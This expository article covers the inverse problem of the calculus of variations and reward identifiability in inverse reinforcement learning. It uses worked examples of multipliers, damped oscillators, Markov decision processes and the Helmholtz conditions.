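# Can Observed Behaviour Determine an Objective? The Inverse Problem of the Calculus of Variations and Reward Identifiability

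## What it means to infer an objective from behaviour

An observer records every path a system takes and wants to know which quantity, if any, the system optimises. For a mechanical system, such as a pendulum, mathematicians call this the inverse problem of the calculus of variations. They start from the equations of motion and look for a quantity that the actual motion makes stationary, meaning that small changes to the path do not change the quantity to first order. For an agent that makes decisions, such as a driver merging onto a motorway, computer scientists call the task inverse reinforcement learning. They start from the agent's choices and look for a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, such that the choices maximise the total reward over time. Here, "objective" means either kind of quantity.

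Both tasks reverse a familiar calculation. A physicist can derive a system's motion from its objective, and an engineer can compute the best behaviour from a reward function. Usually many objectives fit the same behaviour, though for some mechanical systems none does.

### Stationary action

Take a single coordinate x that changes with time t, such as the height of a ball, and write ẋ for its velocity and ẍ for its acceleration. A Lagrangian is a function L(t, x, ẋ). Its integral along a path between two fixed times is the action:

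S = ∫ L(t, x, ẋ) dt

To find the paths that make S stationary, add a small disturbance εη(t) to the path, where η is zero at both ends so that the endpoints stay put. At ε = 0, the rate at which S changes with ε is

dS/dε = ∫ [ (∂L/∂x) η + (∂L/∂ẋ) η̇ ] dt

Integrating the second term by parts moves the time derivative from η onto ∂L/∂ẋ. The boundary term vanishes because η is zero at the ends, which leaves

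dS/dε = ∫ [ ∂L/∂x − d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) ] η dt

On a stationary path this integral is zero for every choice of η. That can happen only if the bracket is zero at every moment, so

d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) − ∂L/∂x = 0

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation. For a ball of mass m at height x, physicists use L = ½mẋ² − mgx, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Then ∂L/∂ẋ = mẋ and ∂L/∂x = −mg, and the equation becomes m(ẍ + g) = 0, the law of falling bodies.

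The derivation does not require S to be as small as possible, despite the traditional name "principle of least action". Replacing L with −L changes the sign of both terms of the equation and leaves the solutions the same, but it turns every minimum of the action into a maximum. Some stationary paths are neither minima nor maxima. A weight on a spring follows a path of least action only over stretches shorter than half a period, and over longer stretches some nearby paths have a smaller action and others a larger one. Specialists treat the sign as unimportant. In *On the inverse problem of calculus of variations*, Nucci and Arthurs (2008) worked backwards from an equation in a number-theory paper, where the original Lagrangian was y′⁴ + 6νy²y′². Their method returned this expression multiplied by −1/12, and they called the factor inessential. Because the sign does not affect the law of motion,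 a mechanical system's equations cannot show whether the system minimises anything.

### Markov decision processes

For agents, the usual setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities for each next state after each action, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from starting there and following the policy.

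A small example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch. Stay keeps the agent where it is, switch moves it to the other state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose that every step the agent begins in B earns 1 and every step it begins in A earns 0. An agent that remains in B for ever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. An agent that starts in A and switches at once collects nothing on that step and then has the value of B, discounted once, which is 9. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the best value available from the next state:

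| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 8.1 |
| A | switch | B | 0 | 9 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 10 |
| B | switch | A | 1 | 9.1 |

The optimal policy is to switch in A and stay in B. Unlike the ball's path, this policy depends on the sign of the objective. If every reward is multiplied by −1, the optimal policy is to stay in A and switch in B.

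### Existence, uniqueness and prediction

For any such system, we can ask whether an objective of the permitted kind exists, whether it is the only one, and, if several fit, whether they all imply the same behaviour in new situations.

Jesse Douglas (1941), in *Solution of the Inverse Problem of the Calculus of Variations*, asked whether a given family of curves is the complete set of extremals of some variational problem, where an extremal is a curve that satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation. Requiring the complete set rules out trivial answers such as the Lagrangian L = 0, which makes every path stationary, not only the observed ones. *The inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (Do and Prince, 2020) excludes L = 0 by a condition that for one coordinate amounts to ∂²L/∂ẋ² ≠ 0, which ensures that the Euler–Lagrange equation determines the acceleration.

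Basic inverse reinforcement learning sets a weaker test, because the observed policy only has to be one of the optimal policies. A constant reward meets this test, since it makes every policy optimal. If the observer requires the observed action to be strictly best, a reward of 1 for that action in each state and 0 for all others is enough. So for agents, the existence of a suitable reward is in doubt only when the observer restricts the reward's form. In the two-state example, no reward that depends only on the current state can make always switching strictly best, because switching in A would require B to have the higher value, and switching in B would require A to have the higher value.

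Uniqueness fails for several reasons:

- **Scale.** Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or a Lagrangian by any non-zero number, leaves the behaviour as it was.
- **Endpoints.** Adding a total-derivative term dΦ/dt to a Lagrangian changes the action only by the difference between Φ at the end and Φ at the start, which is the same for every path between those endpoints; for rewards, potential shaping plays a similar part.
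- **Multipliers.** A law of motion can be multiplied by a non-zero factor, possibly one that varies with time, position and velocity, and several such factors may each produce the Euler–Lagrange equation of a different Lagrangian.
- **The kind of objective.** A straight line is the shortest route between two points and also the path of stationary action for a particle on which no force acts, so an observer who has not decided whether to look for a length or an action can defend either.

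*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a simpler reason, besides constant rewards and rescaling, why behaviour may not determine an agent's reward function. The observed behaviour may be optimal under two quite different reward functions. The set of all objectives that produce the same behaviour is an equivalence class, and an objective is identifiable if the data determine it, either exactly or up to some stated set of changes.

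Whether a large equivalence class is a problem depends on what the observer wants to do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a unique reward is often unnecessary, because every plausible candidate may lead to the same outcome in a given application. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a driver on the same road needs only a reward with the right optimal policies. Economists have long had the harder task of predicting behaviour under new conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when the conditions they face change. A forecaster who wants to predict behaviour under a new regulation therefore needs to know what people want as well as what they did under the old one.

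The two-state agent shows that reward functions that fit the same behaviour equally well can predict opposite behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose that switching out of A has a reward of −5 instead of 0. Switching from A is then worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, while waiting one step and then switching is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The agent still switches in A and stays in B, so its policy doesn't reveal the penalty. Now suppose the environment changes so that both actions in B lead back to A. An agent without the penalty keeps returning to B, the only state where it earns anything. An agent with the penalty would lose 5 for each visit to B and earn 1, so it stays in A.

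This weakens one of the main reasons for wanting a reward function. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, report the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a reward transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does, since even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless. The argument holds for the agent's true reward but, as the toll example shows, not for an arbitrary member of the equivalence class.

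### How much the observer sees

The answers to all three questions also depend on the data, and a single trajectory is the least informative kind. An object that moves at a constant speed of 1, so that x = t, obeys the law ẍ = 0. It also obeys ẍ = 1 − ẋ, under which an object that starts at any other speed gradually approaches a speed of 1. An observer who sees only this path cannot tell the two laws apart, let alone the objectives behind them. Likewise, an optimal agent that starts in B stays there, so the observer never learns what it would have done in A.

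Most of the mathematical results assume that the observer knows the whole law of motion or the whole policy. For a system with n coordinates, this means knowing the path that follows from every choice of n starting positions and n starting velocities. A policy likewise includes the agent's choices in states that it rarely or never enters. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated the case of a known policy separately from the case they considered more realistic, in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. Arora and Doshi give the example of motorway traffic, where researchers have recordings of cars on entry ramps but don't know what each driver would do in every situation.

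In one important case, an observer can estimate the policy to any desired accuracy from a long enough record of behaviour. If an agent randomises so that it tries every action, and every state can be reached from every other, it visits each state repeatedly. Cao and colleagues point out that the observer can then count how often the agent takes each action in each state, and that these frequencies converge to the policy's probabilities. They therefore set aside the statistical problem of estimating the policy and ask what an observer could infer about the reward if they knew the policy perfectly.

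Observing behaviour under several conditions, such as the same agent in two environments or the same particle under different constraints, gives even more information. *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (Prince, Mestdag and Martín de Diego, 2026) compares a particle with no force acting on it to one subject to a magnetic-type force. Under a constraint that ties the velocity in one direction to the position and velocity in the others, both particles obey the same equations of motion, so an observer who saw only the constrained motion could not detect the force. Without the constraint, the first particle moves in a straight line and the second generally does not.

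### Origins of the two problems

The mechanical problem dates from the late nineteenth century. Do and Prince credit Sonin with solving it for one equation in 1886 and the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz with stating the problem in *Ueber die physikalische Bedeutung des Princips der kleinsten Wirkung* (1887). Douglas solved it for two coordinates in 1941, sorting pairs of equations by whether a Lagrangian exists and whether it is unique. In 2016, Do and Prince extended the classification to any number of coordinates and worked it out for three. Carl Jacobi's work complicates the question of priority. Nucci and Arthurs observe that his "last multiplier" is the key to finding a Lagrangian for any single second-order equation, and that neither Helmholtz nor Douglas acknowledged this use of it.

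The question about agents came from control theory. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone observing optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, as Cao and colleagues recount. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. In 1978, for instance, Sargent studied how to infer wages from changes in the demand for labour over time. Russell brought the problem to machine learning in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi, he hoped, among other things, to obtain computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand.

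Two years later Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They called the size of this set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue both when the observer has the whole policy and when the observer has only some trajectories. To choose among these rewards, they proposed the one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. They presented this as a natural heuristic, and a computer can solve the resulting problem efficiently. However, the observer supplies the preference for a wide separation, since every reward in the set accounts for the observed policy.

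## Motion in one coordinate: the free particle and the damped oscillator

Every law of motion in one coordinate has infinitely many Lagrangians, and a single equation describes them all. Some differences between these Lagrangians never affect a prediction, while others leave the observed motion unchanged but alter the predicted response when an outside force acts on the system.

### The multiplier equation

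Suppose that an observer knows the law of motion ẍ = F(t, x, ẋ) and wants a Lagrangian L for it. In full, the Euler–Lagrange equation is

(∂²L/∂ẋ²) ẍ + (∂²L/∂x∂ẋ) ẋ + ∂²L/∂t∂ẋ − ∂L/∂x = 0

Every motion that the law allows must satisfy this equation, so it has to hold for all values of t, x and ẋ once F takes the place of ẍ. Now differentiate it with respect to ẋ and write g for ∂²L/∂ẋ². The term ∂²L/∂x∂ẋ appears twice with opposite signs and drops out, which leaves

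∂g/∂t + ẋ ∂g/∂x + F ∂g/∂ẋ + g ∂F/∂ẋ = 0

The first three terms add up to the rate at which g changes along the motion, so the equation shortens to

dg/dt + g ∂F/∂ẋ = 0

The function g is called the multiplier because multiplying the law of motion by g gives the Euler–Lagrange equation of L, g(ẍ − F) = 0. The earlier condition ∂²L/∂ẋ² ≠ 0 is now g ≠ 0.

The multiplier equation always has solutions, at least locally. Each combination of time, position and velocity lies on exactly one trajectory, so the observer can choose any non-zero function g₀(x, ẋ) as the multiplier at time 0 and carry it along the trajectories, multiplying it by exp(−∫ ∂F/∂ẋ dt). This factor is never zero, so neither is g. Integrating g twice with respect to ẋ gives L up to a term a(t, x)ẋ + b(t, x). Because g satisfies the multiplier equation, the remaining error in the Euler–Lagrange equation depends only on t and x,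 and a suitable choice of b removes it. Gitman and Kupriyanov (2007), in *On the action principle for a system of differential equations*, conclude that one coordinate allows as many inequivalent Lagrangians as there are functions g₀ of two variables.

Sonin solved the one-coordinate problem in 1886, and Gaston Darboux did so in 1894. According to *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (Do and Prince, 2018), Sonin's solution was more general than Helmholtz's result, which gave only necessary conditions for a single equation to be an Euler–Lagrange equation as it stands. In 1941 Douglas called the one-coordinate solution classic and referred readers to the textbooks. He also noted that anyone who has already solved the law of motion can find L by ordinary integration.

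A Lagrangian always exists here because there is one unknown function, L, and only one equation for it to satisfy. With two or more coordinates, the multiplier becomes a matrix that must meet further requirements, called the Helmholtz conditions, and there may be no solution. There may also be no solution in one coordinate if the equation involves higher derivatives. Chan (2017), in *The Multiplier Problem of the Calculus of Variations for Scalar Ordinary Differential*, explains that a fourth-order equation imposes more conditions than there are unknowns. Mark Fels showed in 1996 that such an equation has a multiplier only if two expressions computed from it are both zero. When a multiplier does exist, it is unique up to a constant factor, as *The inverse problem of the calculus of variations for systems of second-order* (2009) notes. The Lagrangian of a fourth-order equation is therefore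 nearly unique when it exists, whereas a single second-order equation always has many.

### Jacobi's last multiplier

Jacobi had arrived at the same equation in the 1840s while working on a different problem. He introduced his last multiplier to complete the solution of a system of equations when all but one of its constants of the motion were already known.

Many copies of the system can be drawn as points in a plane, with position on one axis and velocity on the other. As the copies move, the area of a small patch of points changes at the proportional rate ∂F/∂ẋ. A last multiplier is a density whose product with that area stays constant. *A reappraisal of Lagrangians with non-quadratic velocity dependence and branched Hamiltonians* (2024) defines it as the density of an invariant measure. For a single second-order equation, the condition that the product stays constant is the multiplier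 equation for g.

Any two multipliers g₁ and g₂ that solve the equation change at the same proportional rate, −∂F/∂ẋ, along a trajectory, so their ratio g₁/g₂ is a constant of the motion, though possibly a trivial one such as the number 2. Conversely, multiplying g₁ by any non-zero function of the constants of the motion gives another multiplier, and hence another Lagrangian.

Nucci and Leach (2008), in *An old Method of Jacobi to find Lagrangians*, used this to find Lagrangians for the equation y″ = eʸ − y′/x, where x takes the place of time. Here ∂F/∂y′ = −1/x, so one multiplier is x itself, which gives the Lagrangian ½xy′² + xeʸ. They obtained a second multiplier from the symmetries of the equation, and from the ratio of the two they found that 4xy′ + x²y′² − 2x²eʸ is constant along every solution. Any function of this constant gives a further Lagrangian. The Lagrangian that Nail Ibragimov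 published for the equation in 2005, after much longer calculations, is a special case. Although multipliers are guaranteed to exist, the method does not always give an explicit formula for one. For another of Ibragimov's equations, the multiplier equation gave only the exponential of an integral along the unknown solution. Nucci and Leach considered this of little use and again had to rely on symmetries.

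If the force does not depend on velocity, then ∂F/∂ẋ = 0 and g = 1 is a multiplier. *Lie Groups and Quantum Mechanics* (2008) draws the consequence that in this case every multiplier is a constant of the motion. For a unit mass on a spring, with ẍ = −kx, twice the energy will serve: g = ẋ² + kx². Integrating twice and adjusting b gives

L = ẋ⁴/12 + kx²ẋ²/2 − k²x⁴/4

The Euler–Lagrange equation of this L is (ẋ² + kx²)(ẍ + kx) = 0. The first factor is zero only when the mass is at rest at the centre, so otherwise the equation reduces to the ordinary spring law, ẍ + kx = 0, even though L is very different from kinetic energy minus potential energy.

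### The damped oscillator

Friction is a harder test, because the usual recipe of kinetic minus potential energy has no place for it. A unit mass on a spring with friction obeys

ẍ + cẋ + kx = 0

where c measures the friction and k the stiffness of the spring. For this to be an Euler–Lagrange equation as it stands, g would have to be 1. But F = −cẋ − kx, so the multiplier equation is dg/dt = cg, and g = 1 fails unless c is zero. The simplest solution is g = e^{ct}, which leads to the Lagrangian

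L = e^{ct}(½ẋ² − ½kx²)

Its Euler–Lagrange equation is e^{ct}(ẍ + cẋ + kx) = 0. The exponential is never zero, so the solutions are exactly those of the damped oscillator. According to *Generalized virial theorem for contact Hamiltonian systems* (2023), Harry Bateman proposed this Lagrangian, and Piero Caldirola proposed it again later. Physicists usually call it the Caldirola–Kanai Lagrangian.

In mechanics, a Lagrangian has an associated "energy", the Hamiltonian H = ẋ ∂L/∂ẋ − L. For a spring without friction, H is the mechanical energy and is constant. Three quantities that are equal without friction (c = 0) differ when friction is present. The last column of the table gives their values over one full cycle for c = 0.2 and k = 1, with the mass starting from rest at x = 1.

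| Quantity | Formula | First cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical energy E | ½ẋ² + ½kx² | falls from 0.50 to 0.14 |
| Hamiltonian H | e^{ct}(½ẋ² + ½kx²) | moves between 0.45 and 0.56, back to 0.50 |
| Conserved quantity Q | e^{ct}(½ẋ² + ½cxẋ + ½kx²) | stays at 0.50 |

Only E is the energy that a heat measurement would confirm, since it falls at the rate cẋ² as friction turns it into heat. H is neither the mechanical energy nor conserved. *Quantum mechanics of time-dependent systems. Construction of pure states* derives Q from Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry of the action to a conserved quantity, and notes that Q becomes the ordinary energy when there is no friction. If the mass oscillates, its path is x = A e^{−ct/2} cos(ωt − φ) with ω² = k − c²/4, and Q equals ½ω²A². Q therefore depends on how large the oscillation was at the start, and it stays constant even though the oscillator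 loses energy, because the factor e^{ct} exactly offsets the decay.

The Lagrangian doesn't determine which physical system it describes either. *On the Lewis-Riesenfeld (Dodonov-Man'ko) invariant method* (2015) also interprets it as a frictionless oscillator whose mass and spring constant grow exponentially at the same rate. Under that interpretation, H is the true energy. The paths x(t) are the same in both cases, so an observer who records only positions cannot tell whether the oscillator has friction or a growing mass.

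Bateman's second proposal avoids explicit time dependence in the Lagrangian by adding a coordinate. *Dissipative Hamilton Jacobi Dynamics and the Emergence of Quantum Wave Mechanics* (2026) describes how he paired the oscillator x with a second coordinate y that obeys ÿ − cẏ + ky = 0, so that y gains energy as x loses it. For a unit mass, the Lagrangian of the pair is ẋẏ + ½c(xẏ − ẋy) − kxy. This reproduces the motion of x exactly, but it requires a coordinate that nobody has observed.

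A single coordinate and a Lagrangian without explicit time are also possible. Chandrasekar, Senthilvelan and Lakshmanan, in *On the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian description of the damped linear harmonic oscillator*, found such Lagrangians for every strength of damping. The plainest is for a body slowed by friction alone, with k = 0 and ẋ > 0:

L = ẋ ln ẋ − ẋ − cx

Its multiplier is 1/ẋ, and its Hamiltonian is ẋ + cx. This Hamiltonian is conserved, but it isn't an energy. Dividing it by c gives the position where the body will come to rest. The ratio of the two multipliers, e^{ct} and 1/ẋ, is e^{ct}ẋ, which is constant, as it should be, and equals the velocity at time 0.

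With a spring and weak damping, the conserved quantity of Chandrasekar and colleagues contains a logarithm and an inverse tangent, both restricted to their principal branches so that the quantity has one value at each point. The inverse tangent then jumps each time the velocity passes through zero. Any non-constant conserved quantity that does not involve time must be discontinuous somewhere. Every trajectory spirals in towards rest at the centre, so a quantity that was continuous everywhere would have to take the same value on all of them.

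As c goes to zero, the Lagrangian e^{ct}(½ẋ² − ½kx²) becomes the familiar frictionless one, a property of the exponential multiplier that Gitman and Kupriyanov point out. An observer who requires this limit can rule out the Lagrangian ẋ ln ẋ − ẋ − cx, because it becomes ẋ ln ẋ − ẋ, which still describes a free particle but is not its kinetic energy.

### The free particle

A particle on which no force acts obeys ẍ = 0. Since F = 0, the multiplier equation is dg/dt = 0, and any non-zero constant of the motion will do, including any function of the velocity alone. Offen (2024), in *Machine learning of continuous and discrete variational ODEs with convergence guarantee*, uses this as his example of alternative Lagrangians, which have the same solutions but whose Euler–Lagrange expressions are not constant multiples of each other. Two of them are

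L₁ = ẋ²/2, with g = 1, and L₂ = ẋ⁴/12, with g = ẋ²

The Euler–Lagrange equation of L₁ is ẍ = 0 and that of L₂ is ẋ²ẍ = 0. For a moving particle, both equations describe a straight line at constant speed. (At ẋ = 0 the factor ẋ² is zero, so the comparison excludes a particle at rest.) Observing free motion therefore gives no reason to prefer one Lagrangian to the other, however long the observation lasts and however many starting positions and non-zero velocities the data include.

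The standard way to include a constant force f on the particle is to add the term fx to the Lagrangian. With L₁ the equation of motion becomes ẍ = f, and with L₂ it becomes ẋ²ẍ = f. If f = 1 and the particle starts at ẋ = 2, its initial acceleration is 1 under L₁ and 1/4 under L₂. Six time units later, its speed is 8 under L₁ and about 2.96 under L₂.

The same thing happens with any law of motion. Adding fx to a Lagrangian with multiplier g gives g(ẍ − F) = f, or

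ẍ = F + f/g

The multiplier thus acts as the system's inertia, its resistance to a push. Undisturbed motion determines F but not g. Even a constant factor matters, because ½ẋ² and 5ẋ² describe the same free motion, but under the same push the second particle accelerates a tenth as much.

This disagreement depends on how the push enters the calculation. If an observer knows only that the push raises the acceleration by 1 at every speed, the new law is ẍ = 1. This law has infinitely many Lagrangians, but L₂ + x is not one of them, because its multiplier ẋ² is not constant while the particle accelerates. The prediction of 1/4 therefore depends on both L₂ and the assumption that a push adds fx to whatever Lagrangian the observer has inferred. Anyone who adds a term to an inferred objective to represent new conditions makes an assumption of this kind, including a designer who adds a new penalty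 to an inferred reward.

With that assumption, the observer can also measure the multiplier by applying a push of known size, since g = f/(ẍ − F). If the particle accelerates at 1 under a unit push whatever its position and speed, then g = 1 everywhere and L₂ is ruled out. Alternatively, the observer can exclude L₂ without a push by restricting the form of the objective in advance. Prince and colleagues consider a free particle in three dimensions and allow only Lagrangians that consist of the standard kinetic energy, a potential and a magnetic-type term linear in the velocities. The only remaining freedom is to add a total derivative.

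### Total-derivative terms

Written out, a total-derivative term is ∂Φ/∂t + (∂Φ/∂x)ẋ, where Φ is any function of t and x. Since it is linear in the velocity, its second derivative with respect to ẋ is zero and it leaves g alone. It also contributes nothing to the Euler–Lagrange equation:

d/dt(∂Φ/∂x) − ∂²Φ/∂x∂t − (∂²Φ/∂x²)ẋ = 0

A total derivative adds zero to the Euler–Lagrange expression on every path, including paths the system never takes, so it has no effect even when a force acts. For instance, ½ẋ² + xẋ differs from ½ẋ² by the time derivative of x²/2, and a push f gives ẍ = f with both. Changing the multiplier from 1 to ẋ² preserves the equation only where ẍ = 0, because ẍ and ẋ²ẍ are both zero there, so the change matters once a force makes ẍ nonzero.

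The momentum and the Hamiltonian can change. Offen considers a Lagrangian without explicit time that is multiplied by ρ and gains a constant and a total derivative dΦ/dt, where Φ is a function of position. The momentum ∂L/∂ẋ is then multiplied by ρ and shifted by ∂Φ/∂x, while the Hamiltonian is multiplied by ρ and shifted only by the constant. In the example just given, the momentum is ẋ + x instead of ẋ, although the Hamiltonian is still ½ẋ². An observer should therefore not interpret the momentum of an inferred Lagrangian physically without first fixing Φ.

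If two Lagrangians in one coordinate have the same law of motion and the same multiplier g, their difference is linear in ẋ. Since that difference must contribute nothing to the Euler–Lagrange equation, it is, at least locally, the total derivative of a function Φ. The only freedom in choosing a Lagrangian for a given law of motion is therefore the choice of g and Φ. Douglas treated Lagrangians that differ by a constant factor and a total derivative as a single variational problem. Even under this convention, an arbitrary function of two arguments remains undetermined in one coordinate.

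### What a single trajectory leaves open

An observer who sees only one trajectory cannot write down the multiplier equation. The equation contains ∂F/∂ẋ, the rate at which acceleration changes with velocity at a fixed time and position, and a single trajectory gives only one velocity at each time.

Take the record x = e^{−t}, a body that approaches the origin ever more slowly. It satisfies ẍ + cẋ + kx = 0 whenever c = 1 + k, and so it fits at least these three systems:

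| System | Law of motion | Lagrangian | Acceleration from rest at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repelled from the origin, no friction | ẍ = x | ½ẋ² + ½x² | 1 |
| Friction only | ẍ = −ẋ | ½e^{t}ẋ² | 0 |
| Spring with friction | ẍ = −2ẋ − x | e^{2t}(½ẋ² − ½x²) | −1 |

If someone stops the body at x = 1 and lets go, it moves away from the origin in the first system, stays put in the second and moves towards the origin in the third.

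If the observer assumes that the law is linear with constant coefficients, a single record of a damped oscillator swinging back and forth is enough to determine both c and k from its frequency and rate of decay. Without this assumption, the same record still fits many laws.

### Lagrangians learned from data

Engineers who fit Lagrangians to measurements also face these ambiguities. They usually have a finite number of observed positions, velocities and accelerations, and use a computer to search for a function L whose Euler–Lagrange equation holds at all of them. The trivial answer L = 0 satisfies this requirement, and so does every total time derivative.

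Offen's method starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, for the Lagrangian L and conditions it on the Euler–Lagrange equation at every data point. To exclude trivial solutions, he fixes the value of L and its momentum at one chosen base point. A third condition requires the Euler–Lagrange expression to take a chosen non-zero value at some combination of position, velocity and acceleration that is not a motion of the system. He proves that these conditions lose no generality, because any suitable Lagrangian can be made to meet them by rescaling it and adding a constant and a total derivative. In practice he omits the third condition, which can cause poor scaling, and suggests checking afterwards that the expression is not zero.

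Many Lagrangians still satisfy the data and the conditions. The method's best estimate is the one with the smallest norm. This norm is a measure of size that depends on the kernel, a function the user chooses in advance to specify how smooth L should be. Offen proves that as noise-free data points fill the region of interest, this estimate converges to a true Lagrangian of the system, though not necessarily the one a physicist would write down.

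He also proves that the three conditions determine the Euler–Lagrange expression and the Hamiltonian uniquely, provided that the system has no alternative Lagrangians. This is a reasonable assumption for typical systems with two or more coordinates, but in one coordinate it always fails. The free particle shows how. Choose the base point x = 0, ẋ = 1, and consider

½ẋ² and ẋ⁴/12 + 2ẋ/3 − 1/4

At the base point, both Lagrangians have the value ½, the momentum 1 and, for an acceleration of 1, an Euler–Lagrange expression equal to 1. They meet all three conditions and fit every free motion. At ẋ = 2, however, a unit push produces an acceleration of 1 under the first and 1/4 under the second. The kernel determines which of the two has the smaller norm and is therefore preferred.

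Other researchers avoid the problem by using more information. Offen notes that some assume they can observe the torques acting on a machine, and others assume an explicit mechanical form for L. Observing the torques amounts to measuring the multiplier with a known push, and assuming a form for L amounts to restricting the form of the objective, as Prince and colleagues do.

Velocities and accelerations are often hard to measure, so Offen also treats data consisting only of positions at equal time steps. The computer learns a discrete Lagrangian, which assigns a number to each pair of successive positions x₀ and x₁. The actual motion makes the sum of these numbers stationary. The harmless term here is Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₀), which cancels between neighbouring steps in the sum, except at the two ends. It has the same form as potential shaping with a discount factor of 1.

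We can also choose whether to put friction in the Lagrangian, as Bateman and Caldirola did, or in a separate external force. *Structure-Preserving Gaussian Processes Via Discrete Euler-Lagrange Equations* (2026) uses a separate force, and learns it together with the Lagrangian from triples of successive positions and the control inputs. Like Offen's method, it fixes the value and the momentum of the Lagrangian at an anchor point. It also requires the external force to be zero when position, velocity and control input are all zero. This rules out a constant offset in the external force, but doesn't fully separate the force from the Lagrangian. For the damped oscillator, the Lagrangian ½ẋ² − ½kx² with the force −cẋ and the Lagrangian ½ẋ² with the force −cẋ − kx both meet the requirement on the force. They give the same motion, but the second treats the spring as an outside disturbance rather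 than part of the objective.

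## Motion in two or more coordinates

A law of motion in one coordinate always has infinitely many Lagrangians. A law in two or more coordinates may have infinitely many, only one (up to a constant factor and a total-derivative term), or none. Which case applies can depend on a force too weak for an observer to detect.

### The Helmholtz conditions

Suppose that the coordinates x₁, …, xₙ obey ẍₐ = Fₐ(t, x, ẋ). The multiplier is now an invertible n × n matrix g, which combines the n laws into the Euler–Lagrange equations of some L:

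Σ_b g_ab (ẍ_b − F_b) = d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ_a) − ∂L/∂x_a

Matching the acceleration terms on the two sides gives g_ab = ∂²L/∂ẋ_a∂ẋ_b, the counterpart of the scalar g. A Lagrangian is regular if this matrix is invertible. Do and Prince credit Hirsch with the multiplier version of the problem.

The requirements on g nevertheless carry Helmholtz's name. Douglas worked them out for his 1941 solution, and Sarlet gave them their present form in 1982. They use two matrices that an observer can compute from the law of motion:

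N_ab = −½ ∂F_a/∂ẋ_b and Φ = −∂F/∂x − N² − dN/dt

Here ∂F/∂x is the matrix of derivatives ∂F_a/∂x_b, and d/dt is the rate of change along the motion. N measures how the forces depend on velocity. Φ, the Jacobi endomorphism, acts like a matrix of spring constants for the small gap between neighbouring trajectories, after a correction for the velocity-dependent forces. For two unit masses on separate springs of stiffness k₁ and k₂, N is zero and Φ has k₁ and k₂ on its diagonal.

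A regular Lagrangian exists, at least locally, if and only if some invertible matrix g meets four conditions. The superscript T denotes the transpose.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g = gᵀ | The entries of g are second derivatives of L, and the order of differentiation makes no difference |
| ∂g_ab/∂ẋ_c = ∂g_ac/∂ẋ_b | The order makes no difference to the third derivatives of L either |
| dg/dt = gN + (gN)ᵀ | The velocity-dependent forces fix how g changes along each trajectory |
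| gΦ = (gΦ)ᵀ | Measured with g, a gap in direction a affects direction b exactly as a gap in direction b affects direction a |

With one coordinate, the equation for dg/dt reduces to the earlier equation dg/dt + g ∂F/∂ẋ = 0, and the other three conditions hold automatically. With two coordinates, g has three independent entries. The equation for dg/dt gives three equations for them, the symmetry of gΦ gives one more, and the condition on velocity derivatives gives two. These six equations for three unknown functions usually have no solution.

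Douglas noted that mathematicians had always presumed most laws in several coordinates have no Lagrangian, but that nobody had produced an example. He gave several, including the pair y″ = y² + z², z″ = y, where each prime means differentiation with respect to x, which takes the place of time.

The extra conditions also remove a freedom that every one-coordinate system has, that of multiplying g by any non-zero constant of the motion. Suppose that g and ρg both meet the conditions for some function ρ. The condition on velocity derivatives then requires

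g_ab ∂ρ/∂ẋ_c = g_ac ∂ρ/∂ẋ_b

Since g is invertible and has at least two rows, this holds only if ρ does not depend on the velocities. The equation for dg/dt also makes ρ constant along every trajectory. Since ρ depends only on time and position, and this holds whatever the velocity, ρ must be a constant. So in several coordinates, two Lagrangians with proportional multipliers differ by at most a constant factor and a total derivative.

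### A law of motion with no Lagrangian

A short example in which every Lagrangian fails is

ẍ = −ẏ, ÿ = −y

The coordinate y oscillates like a mass on a spring and drives x, while x has no effect on y. The only non-zero entry of N is N₁₂ = ½, and the only non-zero entry of Φ is Φ₂₂ = 1. The product gΦ therefore has g₁₂ in its upper right corner and 0 in its lower left, and it is symmetric only if g₁₂ = 0. The equation for dg/dt gives

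dg₁₂/dt = ½g₁₁

Since g₁₂ is always zero, its rate of change is also zero, and so g₁₁ = 0. The only non-zero entry is then g₂₂, so the matrix is not invertible. Changing coordinates would not help because, as Douglas noted, it turns the extremals of one problem into the extremals of the transformed problem.

In this system, the one-way coupling rules out a Lagrangian only in combination with the spring. Without the spring, the law is ẍ = −ẏ, ÿ = 0, and L = ẋẏ + ½tẏ² reproduces it.

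Now let x act back on y with a small strength ε, so that ÿ = εẋ − y. The symmetry of gΦ still gives g₁₂ = 0, but the equation for dg₁₂/dt becomes 0 = ½(g₁₁ − εg₂₂). This has an invertible solution, g₁₁ = εg₂₂, with the Lagrangian

L = ε(½ẋ² + yẋ) + ½ẏ² − ½y²

The conditions determine g up to a constant factor, so this Lagrangian is unique apart from scale and total derivatives. At ε = 1 it describes a charged particle in a uniform magnetic field with a spring along y. As ε shrinks to zero, x drops out of the Lagrangian.

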